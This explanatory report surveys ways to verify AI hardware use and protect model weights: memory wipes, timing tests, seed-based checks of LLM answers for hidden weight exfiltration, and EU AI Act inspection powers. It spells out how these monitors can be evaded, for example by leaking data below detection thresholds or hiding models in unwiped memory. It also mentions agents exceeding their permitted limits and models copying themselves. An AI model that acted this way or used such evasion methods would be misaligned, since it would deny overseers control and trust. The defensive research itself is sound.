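An operator who discards 10 percent of the data has about a 1 in 1,800 chance (0.9⁷¹) of passing 71 challenges. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit close to this formula for the version in which the inspector sends all the data.

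Finding a small model in a large rack takes many more challenges. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each. A hidden 1 GB model would take up about 0.005 percent of that memory, so the inspector has to confirm that the operator erased more than 99.99 percent. The inspector needs about 57,500 challenges for a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one missing location. These would take just under a minute at 1 ms each.

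### Generating the data on the device

Sending all the data is the simplest option but a slow one for large machines. For a full rack, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a 2026 post by the engineering company Amodo Design, puts the amount at 500 TB. A 400-gigabit connection carries 50 GB per second, so the transfer would take

500,000 GB ÷ 50 GB per second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

The inspector can send only a short seed, from which the device generates the data to fill its memory. But the operator could then keep only the seed, use the memory for a hidden model, and recalculate any piece of data the inspector asked for. So recalculating a missing piece has to take longer than the deadline for answering.

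Bursuc and colleagues achieve this by making the pieces depend on each other. Each piece, called a label, is a hash:

label = hash(position, labels of the earlier positions it depends on)

If each label depended only on the one before it, the operator could keep every hundredth label and use the other 99 percent of the memory for something else. The device could still answer a challenge by starting from the nearest earlier stored label and calculating at most 99 hashes, which takes a few millionths of a second.

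Each label therefore depends on several earlier ones, in a pattern called a depth-robust graph. If the operator deletes many labels, the device can rebuild some of them only through a long series of hashes. Each hash needs the result of the one before, so the device cannot speed this up by dividing the work among several processors.

Earlier protocols that used a seed had serious drawbacks, according to Gil-Pons and colleagues. One from 2011 takes time that grows with the square of the memory size. Another from 2014 is much faster but is proven to erase only 1/32 of the memory. The design by Bursuc and colleagues can erase nearly all of the memory, because each new label overwrites information that the calculation no longer needs. The erasing program itself has to stay in memory.

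Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven of these protocols on three small microcontrollers with 138 to 440 KB of memory. The protocols worked, though slow devices could take several seconds, and none was best in every setting. Network speed mattered more than earlier theoretical work had suggested. A single AI chip has hundreds of thousands of times as much memory as these devices, so these results are little help in estimating how long a data centre would take.

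### Why every device has to be wiped at once

A device that has discarded some of its data could get the answer from another machine. Most early protocols assumed the device could not communicate with other machines, which in practice meant jamming its radio signals or putting it in a metal cage.

Bursuc and colleagues use the deadline instead. A distant accomplice may help the device prepare before each challenge, but cannot receive the challenge and send back an answer in time. The inspector therefore only has to make sure that no accomplice is nearby.

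A device in a data centre could cheat by fetching a label from a nearby server. Network switches pass data on within millionths of a second, so a 1 ms deadline leaves plenty of time to do this. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in 1 ms, so even a machine 100 km away could answer in time over a direct link.

If the inspector wiped one server after another, the operator could move the hidden model to a server that had not been checked yet or had already passed. The same trick works with two disks in one machine. The inspector therefore has to wipe all the connected devices together and send challenges to all of them in an unpredictable order. Any machine left out has to be disconnected first.

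### What Amodo Design found

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card. The program erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state disk.

The hardest part was working out which memory the program could safely overwrite. An operating system normally gives each program "virtual" memory and controls where the data are stored, so a program that seems to be filling the memory chips may be filling a disk. Amodo's engineers built their program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux, where it had direct access to the memory. When they got the boundaries of the safe memory wrong, the system stopped the program or crashed.

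They then measured how fast larger machines can calculate labels, using a server with NVIDIA H200s. The server's ordinary processor managed 40.9 million hashes per second. With a deadline of 1 ms, a cheating operator could calculate

40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

before having to answer. The engineers chose a graph in which rebuilding a missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 ms, so the answer would be late. The number has to be a power of two, and 65,536 is the smallest one above 40,900. With a deadline of 2 ms, the operator could calculate 81,800 hashes and would have time to cheat, so the graph would need to require 131,072.

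The calculation also depends on the inspector knowing the operator's fastest hardware. A processor 1.6 times as fast as the one Amodo tested could rebuild the label in time. For the same reason, the engineers use a hash function that suits the processor for the ordinary memory and one that suits the GPU for the GPU's memory. This makes it harder to use either one to cheat on the other's memory check.

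A more demanding graph takes longer to build because the device must calculate many temporary labels that it later discards. Filling 130 GiB (140 GB) with a single graph requires about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each, but the device must calculate 9.1 trillion to get them. At 40.9 million per second, this would take more than 61 hours.

The engineers reduced the time by dividing the memory into small chunks, each with its own graph. A chunk of 65,536 labels takes up 2 MiB and needs far fewer temporary labels for each one it keeps. Many chunks can also be filled in parallel. From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping one rack-mounted compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. The company has not published a test on a GB200 itself.

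The chunks also save the inspector work, because the inspector only has to calculate the correct labels for the chunks that the challenges will hit. For the rack of 100 chips and 57,500 challenges, that is less than 1 percent of the chunks, and the inspector can calculate their labels in advance.

The company's first version of these results mistakenly left out part of the requirement that a stored label must be hard to rebuild, which affected the wipe times. The figures above come from the corrected version.

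### Disks, switches and protected memory

Disks take far longer to wipe than memory chips. Amodo's engineers filled a 1 TB solid-state disk, which would take about four minutes at its advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. It took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second. The speed dropped sharply after the first 12 GiB because such disks have a small fast area and a much larger slow one. At the same average speed, a GB200 system with 15 TB of disks would take about 24 hours.

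Writing to several disks at once might shorten this, and newer disks may be faster. Amodo is also considering whether data centres could keep their disks outside the compute trays. The inspector could then wipe the trays in under an hour, but would have to stop the operator from loading a hidden model from the disks afterwards.

Some memory will always escape the wipe, because it holds the erasing program, the drivers that operate the GPU, or security keys. Samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB with a minimal version of Linux, though further work is needed to add the GPU drivers without using much more space. If each of 18 trays in a rack kept 1 GiB, the inspector could not account for 18 GiB across the rack. That is enough to hold a four-bit model with more than 30 billion parameters, split across the trays.

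Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. An operator might also use chips with more memory than their specification states, and filling the declared amount would then leave the rest free.

### After the wipe

A successful wipe shows only what the memory held during the check. As soon as the check ends, the operator could reload a hidden model from a machine that the inspector did not wipe.

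*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore combines wipes with a strict limit on incoming data. After each wipe, the operator reloads the approved model through a fast channel that accepts only listed models. All other data goes through a connection limited to 100 KB per second for each rack. At that rate, a 3 GB part of a hidden model takes more than eight hours to arrive, and a wipe during that time erases whatever has arrived.

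This works best if wipes are frequent, and the essay calls for one every few minutes. Amodo estimates that a wipe takes 43 minutes, which is much too long for that. A tray wiped once a day would be out of service 3 percent of the time, and one wiped every two hours 36 percent, not counting the challenges and reloading the model. With daily wipes, an operator could bring up to 8.6 GB of undeclared data into each rack between wipes.

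Even if the memory were wiped every minute, there would be time to transfer about 6 MB between wipes. An operator could exploit this with a model made of thousands of tiny parts that work independently. The essay reports no known case of a 100 GB model being divided into 20,000 such parts and keeping its performance, but does not rule it out.

The essay rates memory wipes as "maybe impractical", mainly because an inspector may not know about all the memory in the operator's hardware. It is more optimistic about proof of memory, which does not interrupt the service. The inspector reruns a sample of the declared requests, measures how much memory they need, and compares the total for all requests with the capacity of the servers. This is the same comparison as in the estimate of weights and cache for eight H200s, but it uses measurements instead of assumptions. An operator could still hide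 a model small enough to fit within the margin of error.

In the monitoring system for data centres that Cankaya designed, repeated checks of memory are likewise an optional addition to network taps.

### Keeping an idle chip's memory full

If an operator declares a chip idle, the inspector can keep the chip's memory full for the whole idle period. A memory-exhaustion protocol proposed in December 2025 starts like a proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends a seed, and the chip fills 99 percent of its memory with data that take a long time to generate.

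The inspector then sends new random numbers as often as the connection allows. The chip expands each number into a mask, a string of ones and zeros as long as the stored data. It multiplies the two strings bit by bit, adds up the results and reports whether the total is odd or even. For example, if the stored data were 1011 and the mask 1101, the products would be 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their total is 2, so the chip would report "even".

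Each answer depends on roughly half of the stored bits, and a mask selects a different half each time. A chip that has discarded a noticeable part of the data would have to regenerate it for almost every answer. The inspector allows twice the time that a chip holding all the data needs, which is too short for this. A guess is right half the time, so the chance of guessing 20 answers in a row correctly is about one in a million.

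With this method, the chip has to read nearly everything it has stored to produce each answer, whereas in a proof of secure erasure it looks up a single label. Reading 80 GB takes an H100 at least 24 ms. If the inspector sends the next number as soon as an answer arrives, the chip has little time for other work.

In theory, a chip could still use the full memory for a hidden calculation by reversibly changing the data and restoring them before the next answer. Computer scientists call this catalytic computation. The proposal's author thinks it is probably not very useful to a cheater.

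The author calls the protocol itself very brittle and says the write-up probably contains major errors. The basic version assumes a single device, but a real server also has disks and an ordinary processor. The disks are probably too slow to supply missing data in time, but the processor might be able to do part of the calculation. Replacing the odd-or-even sum with a matrix multiplication might solve this, because GPUs have a greater advantage over ordinary processors at that task. The author had not tested either version on an H100.

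It is also unclear whether anyone needs such a protocol because, as its author points out, an inspector can tell whether a chip is idle by checking if it is hot. The proposal includes a sketch for chips running approved work, but the sketch relies on a way of scrambling programs that would slow them down enormously.

### Timing tests on a working chip

A chip that serves customers needs most of its memory and time for that work, so an inspector can only make smaller demands on it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways to detect other activity from how long a chip takes to complete a task. The inspector sends the task with a new random number, so that the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, and measures the time until the correct result arrives.

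| Test | What the chip does | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until one gives a hash below a set value | Other use of the processing units and memory |
| Sequential puzzle | Squares very large numbers again and again | Other use of the general-purpose processing units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices | Other use of the tensor cores, the units that do most of the work in AI models |
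| Memory residency | Calculates a hash from 60 GB of stored data | Moving the data out of the GPU's fast memory |

The three puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same chip. On an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller GPU, the hash puzzle slowed moderately alongside a model that used about 2 GB of memory and slowed more alongside one that used 9 GB. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more. Monfared and colleagues report these delays only in graphs.

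Another weakness of the hash puzzle is that the chip finds each answer by chance. Solution times vary about as much as their average, so one slow answer doesn't indicate a hidden job. The average of 300 solutions, the number used in the comparison with language models, typically has an error of about 6 percent. It would reveal a hidden job that slowed the puzzle by 20 percent, but not one that slowed it by 5 percent. Solution times for the sequential puzzle vary much less.

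If the operator has declared that the chip is serving a model, the inspector would also expect some delay from that work and would need to know how much.

### Checking that data stay in fast memory

The memory-residency test is closer to a proof of secure erasure. The inspector has the operator store a large block of random data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory and leave it there. At random intervals of up to two minutes, the inspector asks for a hash that requires the GPU to read scattered parts of the block. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a hidden model, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower connection.

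On an H100 with a 60 GB block, this added more than 350 ms over 550 measurements, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. The difference was still visible when the researchers sent the challenges over a network. In another test, they ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip. The chip's memory could not hold both the model and the block, so part of the block moved to ordinary memory and the answers slowed noticeably.

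The researchers compared a block that was entirely in fast memory with one that was entirely outside it, but an operator might move only a small part of a block out. If the delay grows in proportion to the amount moved, freeing 1 GB would add about 6 ms, which would be much harder to notice over a busy network.

The operator could also send the task to another GPU. To make this harder, Monfared and colleagues propose scrambling the block with a fingerprint based on the chip's rounding errors, which differ between types of GPU. The fingerprint would expose a different type of GPU but not a second H100.

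In a ten-minute comparison, the puzzles ran continuously and used extra power and memory. The hash and sequential puzzles also noticeably slowed the language model that was serving users. The memory-residency test barely affected power or speed, but it permanently occupies 60 GB. On an H100 with 80 GB, that leaves 20 GB for the declared work, too little for many of the models customers use. The operator could instead use that 20 GB to run a hidden model with up to 40 billion parameters at four bits each, and the test would not detect it.

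Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for raising an alarm, and they did not measure how often their tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They describe the results as statistical indications and say the tests are "not designed to deliver cryptographic proof".

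## How can outgoing traffic be checked for copied model weights?

An inspector could measure a chip's current and fill its memory without noticing that someone had copied the model and taken it elsewhere. If the copy leaves over the network, its size sets a minimum time:

copy time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

The table applies this to Mistral's Large 4, stored at one byte per parameter and in its most heavily compressed version.

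| Connection speed | 1.05 TB | 233 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 23 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 97 days | 22 days |

If security staff take a day to notice that someone is copying the full weights, a thief sending data at 1 Mbit/s will have about 1 percent of them by then, while one sending at 1 Gbit/s will have finished long before. A provider can therefore gain time by limiting how fast its machines can send data out and by logging how much each one sends. A transfer at 1 Mbit/s adds about 11 GB a day, which stands out in the logs of a machine that normally sends 2 GB a day.

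In May 2025 Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth among its measures to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic explained that these limits make the weights' large size an advantage for the defender, because its systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. It expected the limits eventually to become so low that a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Setting the limits had also forced the company to find out what data leaves its systems.

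### Why volume is not enough

The normal outgoing traffic of a service that answers customers may be much larger than a copy of the model. Cankaya estimates traffic of 600 gigabits per second for a site with 200,000 chips, and at that rate the full weights of Large 4 equal 14 seconds of traffic. A limit high enough to serve customers would also let the weights through, so the provider has to check the content of the answers.

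*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls a server and could hide data in answers that look ordinary. Filters that search for long strings of numbers or improbable text take little compute, but a capable attacker can get past them. The researchers instead compare the answers with what the model should have written.

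This is possible because the randomness in a model's choice of words comes from a program. Given the same starting number, called a seed, the program produces the same "random" numbers again. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out nearly every token that an honest server would have sent. The check works as follows:

1. The provider logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and software.
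2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the model's scores at every position.
4. With the logged seed, it calculates how plausible each token in the answer is.
5. Security staff investigate if too many tokens are implausible.

Processing a finished answer in one pass is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it token by token. It also prevents one deviation from invalidating the rest of the comparison, because the server evaluates each token using the tokens that precede it in that answer.

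### Two estimates of plausibility

Because of rounding differences, an honest server can still send a different token from the one the verification server expects. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the distinct points in the answers, the next token was always the same, and at nearly all the others it was one of two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the next token was always the same at 99.8 percent of the points.

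The verification server therefore has to estimate whether rounding could explain a mismatch. The estimate depends on how the software turns probabilities into a token. Some programs, including Ollama, lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, use the seed to draw a number and choose the token at that point. Suppose "river" covers 0 to 0.6, "stream" 0.6 to 0.9 and "lamp" 0.9 to 1, and the number is 0.59. An honest server would normally send "river", but a small rounding error could move the boundary and produce "stream".

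The estimator for these programs, Token-IPT-DiFR, centers a narrow bell curve on 0.59 and measures how much of it lies in each token's stretch. With a standard deviation of 0.01, "river" gets 84 percent, "stream" 16 percent and "lamp" almost none.

vLLM uses another procedure. It adds a random number from the seed to each token's score and chooses the highest total. The matching estimator, Token-DiFR, calculates the chance that small errors in the scores would have put the sent token on top. Rinberg and colleagues used it in all their experiments.

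### How much could still leak

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They did not try to guess what an attacker would do. They calculated the most hidden data that any answer could carry and still pass:

hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the check would accept)

A token position can carry one bit if the check accepts two tokens there, and no information if it accepts only one.

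On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plausibility score gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible rating, so the researchers also looked at how highly the model ranked each token before random numbers affected the choice. In their main results, an implausible token among the model's top eight counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits. An implausible token ranked lower counts as "dangerous" and could carry about 16 bits.

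For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the amount of hidden data that answers could carry to less than 0.5 percent of the unchecked amount. If a service sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model through its answers would take over 200 days instead of one, and by then the model may have lost much of its value. The researchers based this calculation on the prompts they tried and leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that allow more variation.

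The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. Its abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent of honest tokens, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. For 500-token answers, a rate of 1 percent would produce an average of five false alarms per answer, and the lower rate would produce one every 20 answers.

Rerunning a sample of messages costs little. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, the provider must sample 460 messages for a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, or 12,460 for the same chance of including at least 100. Rinberg and colleagues assume messages of 2 KB, so a service that sends 1 TB a day sends 500 million messages, and 12,460 is 0.0025 percent of that total. At roughly 500 tokens each and an assumed $3 per million tokens, rerunning the 12,460 messages would cost about $19. The isolated machines and the secure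 log would cost far more.

### What the check takes for granted

The provider has to trust several things that an intruder would try to corrupt:

- The verification server runs its code correctly. It can be slow, so the provider could disconnect it from other networks or have a separate team operate it.
- The log contains every message and nobody can alter it. No answer leaves without a matching request.
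- Nobody can predict or influence which records the server will check.
- The verification server does not leak the weights itself. The provider can restrict its output to the results of the checks.
- Nobody can steer the random numbers.
- No data leave by other routes, such as the timing of messages, a backup or a developer's laptop.

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an attacker can influence the random seed. Their general description of the attacker allows customers to choose the seed, but in an appendix they require that no attacker can influence it and warn that the check becomes much weaker otherwise.

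A flagged answer may also have an innocent cause. Anthropic once had a software bug that kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. This kind of check would probably have flagged it, but staff would still have had to work out that the cause was a bug rather than theft.

### Measuring honest variation

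The less an honest server's answers vary, the less room there is for a leak. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured this variation across different GPUs, different ways of splitting a model among chips and different software. They used a simpler version of the Token-DiFR score:

gap = total of the token the checker would choose − total of the token sent

Each total is the model's score plus the random number from the seed. The gap is how far the answer's word falls below the highest total. If the checker's totals are 14.20 for "river", 14.17 for "stream" and 6.10 for "lamp", the gaps are 0, 0.03 and 8.10. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.03, but not one of 8.10. The checker caps very large gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens.

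The researchers ran each of three models in its correct configuration and in several wrong ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A value of 1 means that a batch of tokens from the wrong configuration always scores worse than one from the correct configuration, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
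|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Detecting small changes takes many tokens because most tokens come out the same. The method is still far more sensitive than tests that don't use the seed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it can detect eight-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues could not do reliably.

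The results depend on which variation the checker accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues write that over 98 percent of tokens match between provider and checker, but their table gives 97 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and 95 percent with the HuggingFace software. The average gap with HuggingFace was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for four-bit weights, even though HuggingFace was running the right model. The researchers left HuggingFace out of their main honest group for this model, and a checker who accepted it would have to tolerate larger gaps from every provider. When provider and checker used the same GPUs and software, even the small change in temperature became detectable within a few thousand tokens.

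*DiFR* also describes a way to compare the model's internal calculations. This method can recognise four-bit weights from only two tokens, but the provider has to save a short fingerprint of the calculations with the answer. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it, so the seed-based check is still needed when the concern is hidden data.

### Watching continuously without piling up false alarms

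A provider that looks for leaks never stops testing. If a test has a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each answer and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 honest answers is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but a patient thief could then stay below it in every answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines weak evidence from many answers into a running total that the provider can check after each one.

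The total starts at 1. The provider first uses trusted servers to find out how often an honest answer contains a suspicious mismatch. Call this rate q. After each new answer, it multiplies the total by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer has such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ determines how strongly one answer counts. Suppose q is 10 percent and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the total by 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and any other answer multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The alarm goes off at 200.

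| Answer | Suspicious mismatch? | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | No | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | Yes | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.5 | 83.2 |
| 5 | No | 0.5 | 41.6 |
| 6 | Yes | 5.5 | 228.8: alarm |

At an honest server, one answer in ten is suspicious, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The total therefore stays at 1 on average, although it usually shrinks. For example, one suspicious answer and nine others bring it from 1 down to about 0.01. If more than 1 in 200 honest servers ever reached 200, the average over all of them would exceed 1. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5 percent, no matter how long the provider watches or how often it checks the total.

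The example keeps λ fixed, but in the actual method λ depends on the earlier answers and is zero until they show more mismatches than expected. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also keep seven running totals, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and average them. Counting answers with any mismatch would be nearly useless, since 41 to 87 percent of honest answers had at least one, depending on the model. Six of the seven definitions therefore count only mismatches where the checker's two leading candidates were clearly apart, because rounding seldom causes those.

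The researchers have to estimate the honest rate q from a limited number of recordings, so they use a cautious upper estimate. They calibrated each model on 125 answers. Even if none of these contained a certain kind of mismatch, the method would assume a rate of up to 5.6 percent. This slows detection but protects honest servers from false alarms. The overall limit on false alarms is 1 percent, which includes 0.5 percent for the chance that an estimate is still too low.

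The researchers tested the method on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each kind of leak. When the simulated intruder did not know the seed, the alarm went off in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never went off for honest answers. For comparison, they also tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as "dangerous" under Rinberg and colleagues' categories. That rule missed all these leaks and flagged nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this rule and had deliberately left open how to combine the scores.

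An intruder who knew the seed was much harder to catch. At the highest leak rate tested, the alarm went off in every stream for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B, but in only 1.7 percent of streams for OLMoE-1B-7B and in none for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose honest answers contain more large mismatches, which makes a leak harder to detect.

Leaks of about 0.03 bits per token went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, a server sending 1 TB of text a day, at four bytes per token, would take about three years to leak 1.05 TB of weights, even if every answer carried part of them. The limit offers little protection for a password or an access key, which is much smaller.

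The guarantee against false alarms applies only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those used for calibration. A software update or a change in what customers ask may require recalibration. The 1,000 streams came from resampling a much smaller set of recorded answers, so they provide little evidence about the effects of such changes. None of these researchers have tested their methods with speculative decoding. Karvonen and colleagues expect that their method could work with it if the server recorded how it arrived at each token.

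### Who could run the check

Rerunning a model's answers requires its weights. Karvonen and colleagues point out that providers can check their own traffic, and that customers can check open models but not closed ones. Most outsiders therefore can't check closed models, where the check matters most because the weights aren't already public.

For open models, the check can still reveal a wrong configuration. Customers don't need the seed if they set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues tested five services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to the original model's, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the eight-bit version it advertised. The other three services' answers differed more, and for two of them this was probably largely because they used an older conversation format. A dishonest provider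 could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero, so checking answers at other temperatures would require the seed.

Customers need to set the seed to verify ordinary answers, but Rinberg and colleagues advise providers not to let them, because it could help someone steal the model weights.

To check a closed model for leaks, an outside inspector would need the provider's logs and seeds, and either a copy of the weights or access to a sealed facility that holds them, such as the guarded computers proposed for recomputing declared work. The copy would need protection from theft. With traffic records alone, the inspector could add up the outgoing data and calculate how long it would have taken to send out the weights, but could not tell whether the model's answers contained them.

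## What does the law let outsiders demand, and what does it forbid?

An operator can keep its logs, seeds and weights from an outside inspector unless a law or a contract requires it to share them. The European Union's AI Act creates such obligations for any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these obligations through its AI Office.

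### When a provider has to report a model

The obligations depend on how much computation went into training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable and poses a systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

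Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total computation beforehand. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

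Providers may count operations or chip-hours, using the same two formulas as an outside estimator. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that the new one learned from.

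A company can therefore use many more chip-hours than it reports without breaking the rules. An inspector trying to account for all the chip-hours used at a site would need a separate record of the excluded work.

The estimate is also allowed an error of 30 percent, which matters for models near the threshold. The earlier estimate for Mistral's Large 4, 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just under the threshold of 10²⁵. But the model's three weeks of reinforcement learning also count. If they occupied all 3,800 chips at only 5 percent utilisation, they added 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and took the total past the threshold. Since the amount of text and the utilisation are guesses, the example does not show whether Mistral had to notify the Commission.

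### What the paperwork contains

Providers also have to keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's architecture, its training, and the computing resources and energy it used. The AI Office can ask for the documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

Companies that build the model into their own products receive a shorter version that covers the architecture, the number of parameters and the infrastructure the model needs. These companies should therefore be able to apply the weight-memory formula without guessing. Providers of free open-source models do not have to prepare either document unless the model poses a systemic risk.

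The energy figure is a weak check on the compute figure. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider who does not know a model's energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used. Both figures then come from the same records, so an error in one will carry over to the other. The regulator adds that the EU's standards bodies have yet to deliver detailed requirements. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted companies on how to measure energy use in training and inference.

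Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents, which under the Commission's guidelines include serious security breaches in which someone copies the weights or the model copies itself. A provider whose traffic checks reveal such a breach is legally required to report it.

### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91* lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis for all the others, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model and its training.

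If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what "access" may include:

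- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The Commission can set a minimum speed for this access and make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Without such logs, a provider would find it harder to recognise the test questions and prepare special answers. When choosing experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months, which may exclude some of the most experienced people.

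*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

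### Do these powers reach a data centre's logs?

The Commission's list of possible types of access does not name job logs. The Commission has a good case for obtaining some of these logs and a weak case for others.

The Commission can probably get access to logs from the servers that run the model, since they are part of the hosting infrastructure and the provider's engineers can read them. Article 91 is a better basis for requesting training logs. The provider has to estimate its training compute and document its assumptions, so the Commission can reasonably ask for the records behind the estimate.

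Records of everything else on the site are harder to obtain. Articles 91 and 92 concern a particular general-purpose model and its provider, so the Commission would have to explain why other jobs bear on that provider's compliance. It might suspect, for example, that some of them trained a model the provider should have reported.

Neither article mentions entering a building, clamping a coil around a power cable or filling a chip's memory with random data. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, explicitly allows the Commission to inspect the premises of the largest online platforms. An AI provider might agree to physical measurements, but the Commission would have trouble requiring them under either article.

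### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked about safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

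Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the requests were about safety and security. The Commission has not named the companies. By either account, the requests were more about policies and documents than about what particular chips had been running.

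In September, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments would let it examine a model without relying on the provider's tests, but would not show it what else the provider's chips were doing.

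### What American laws add

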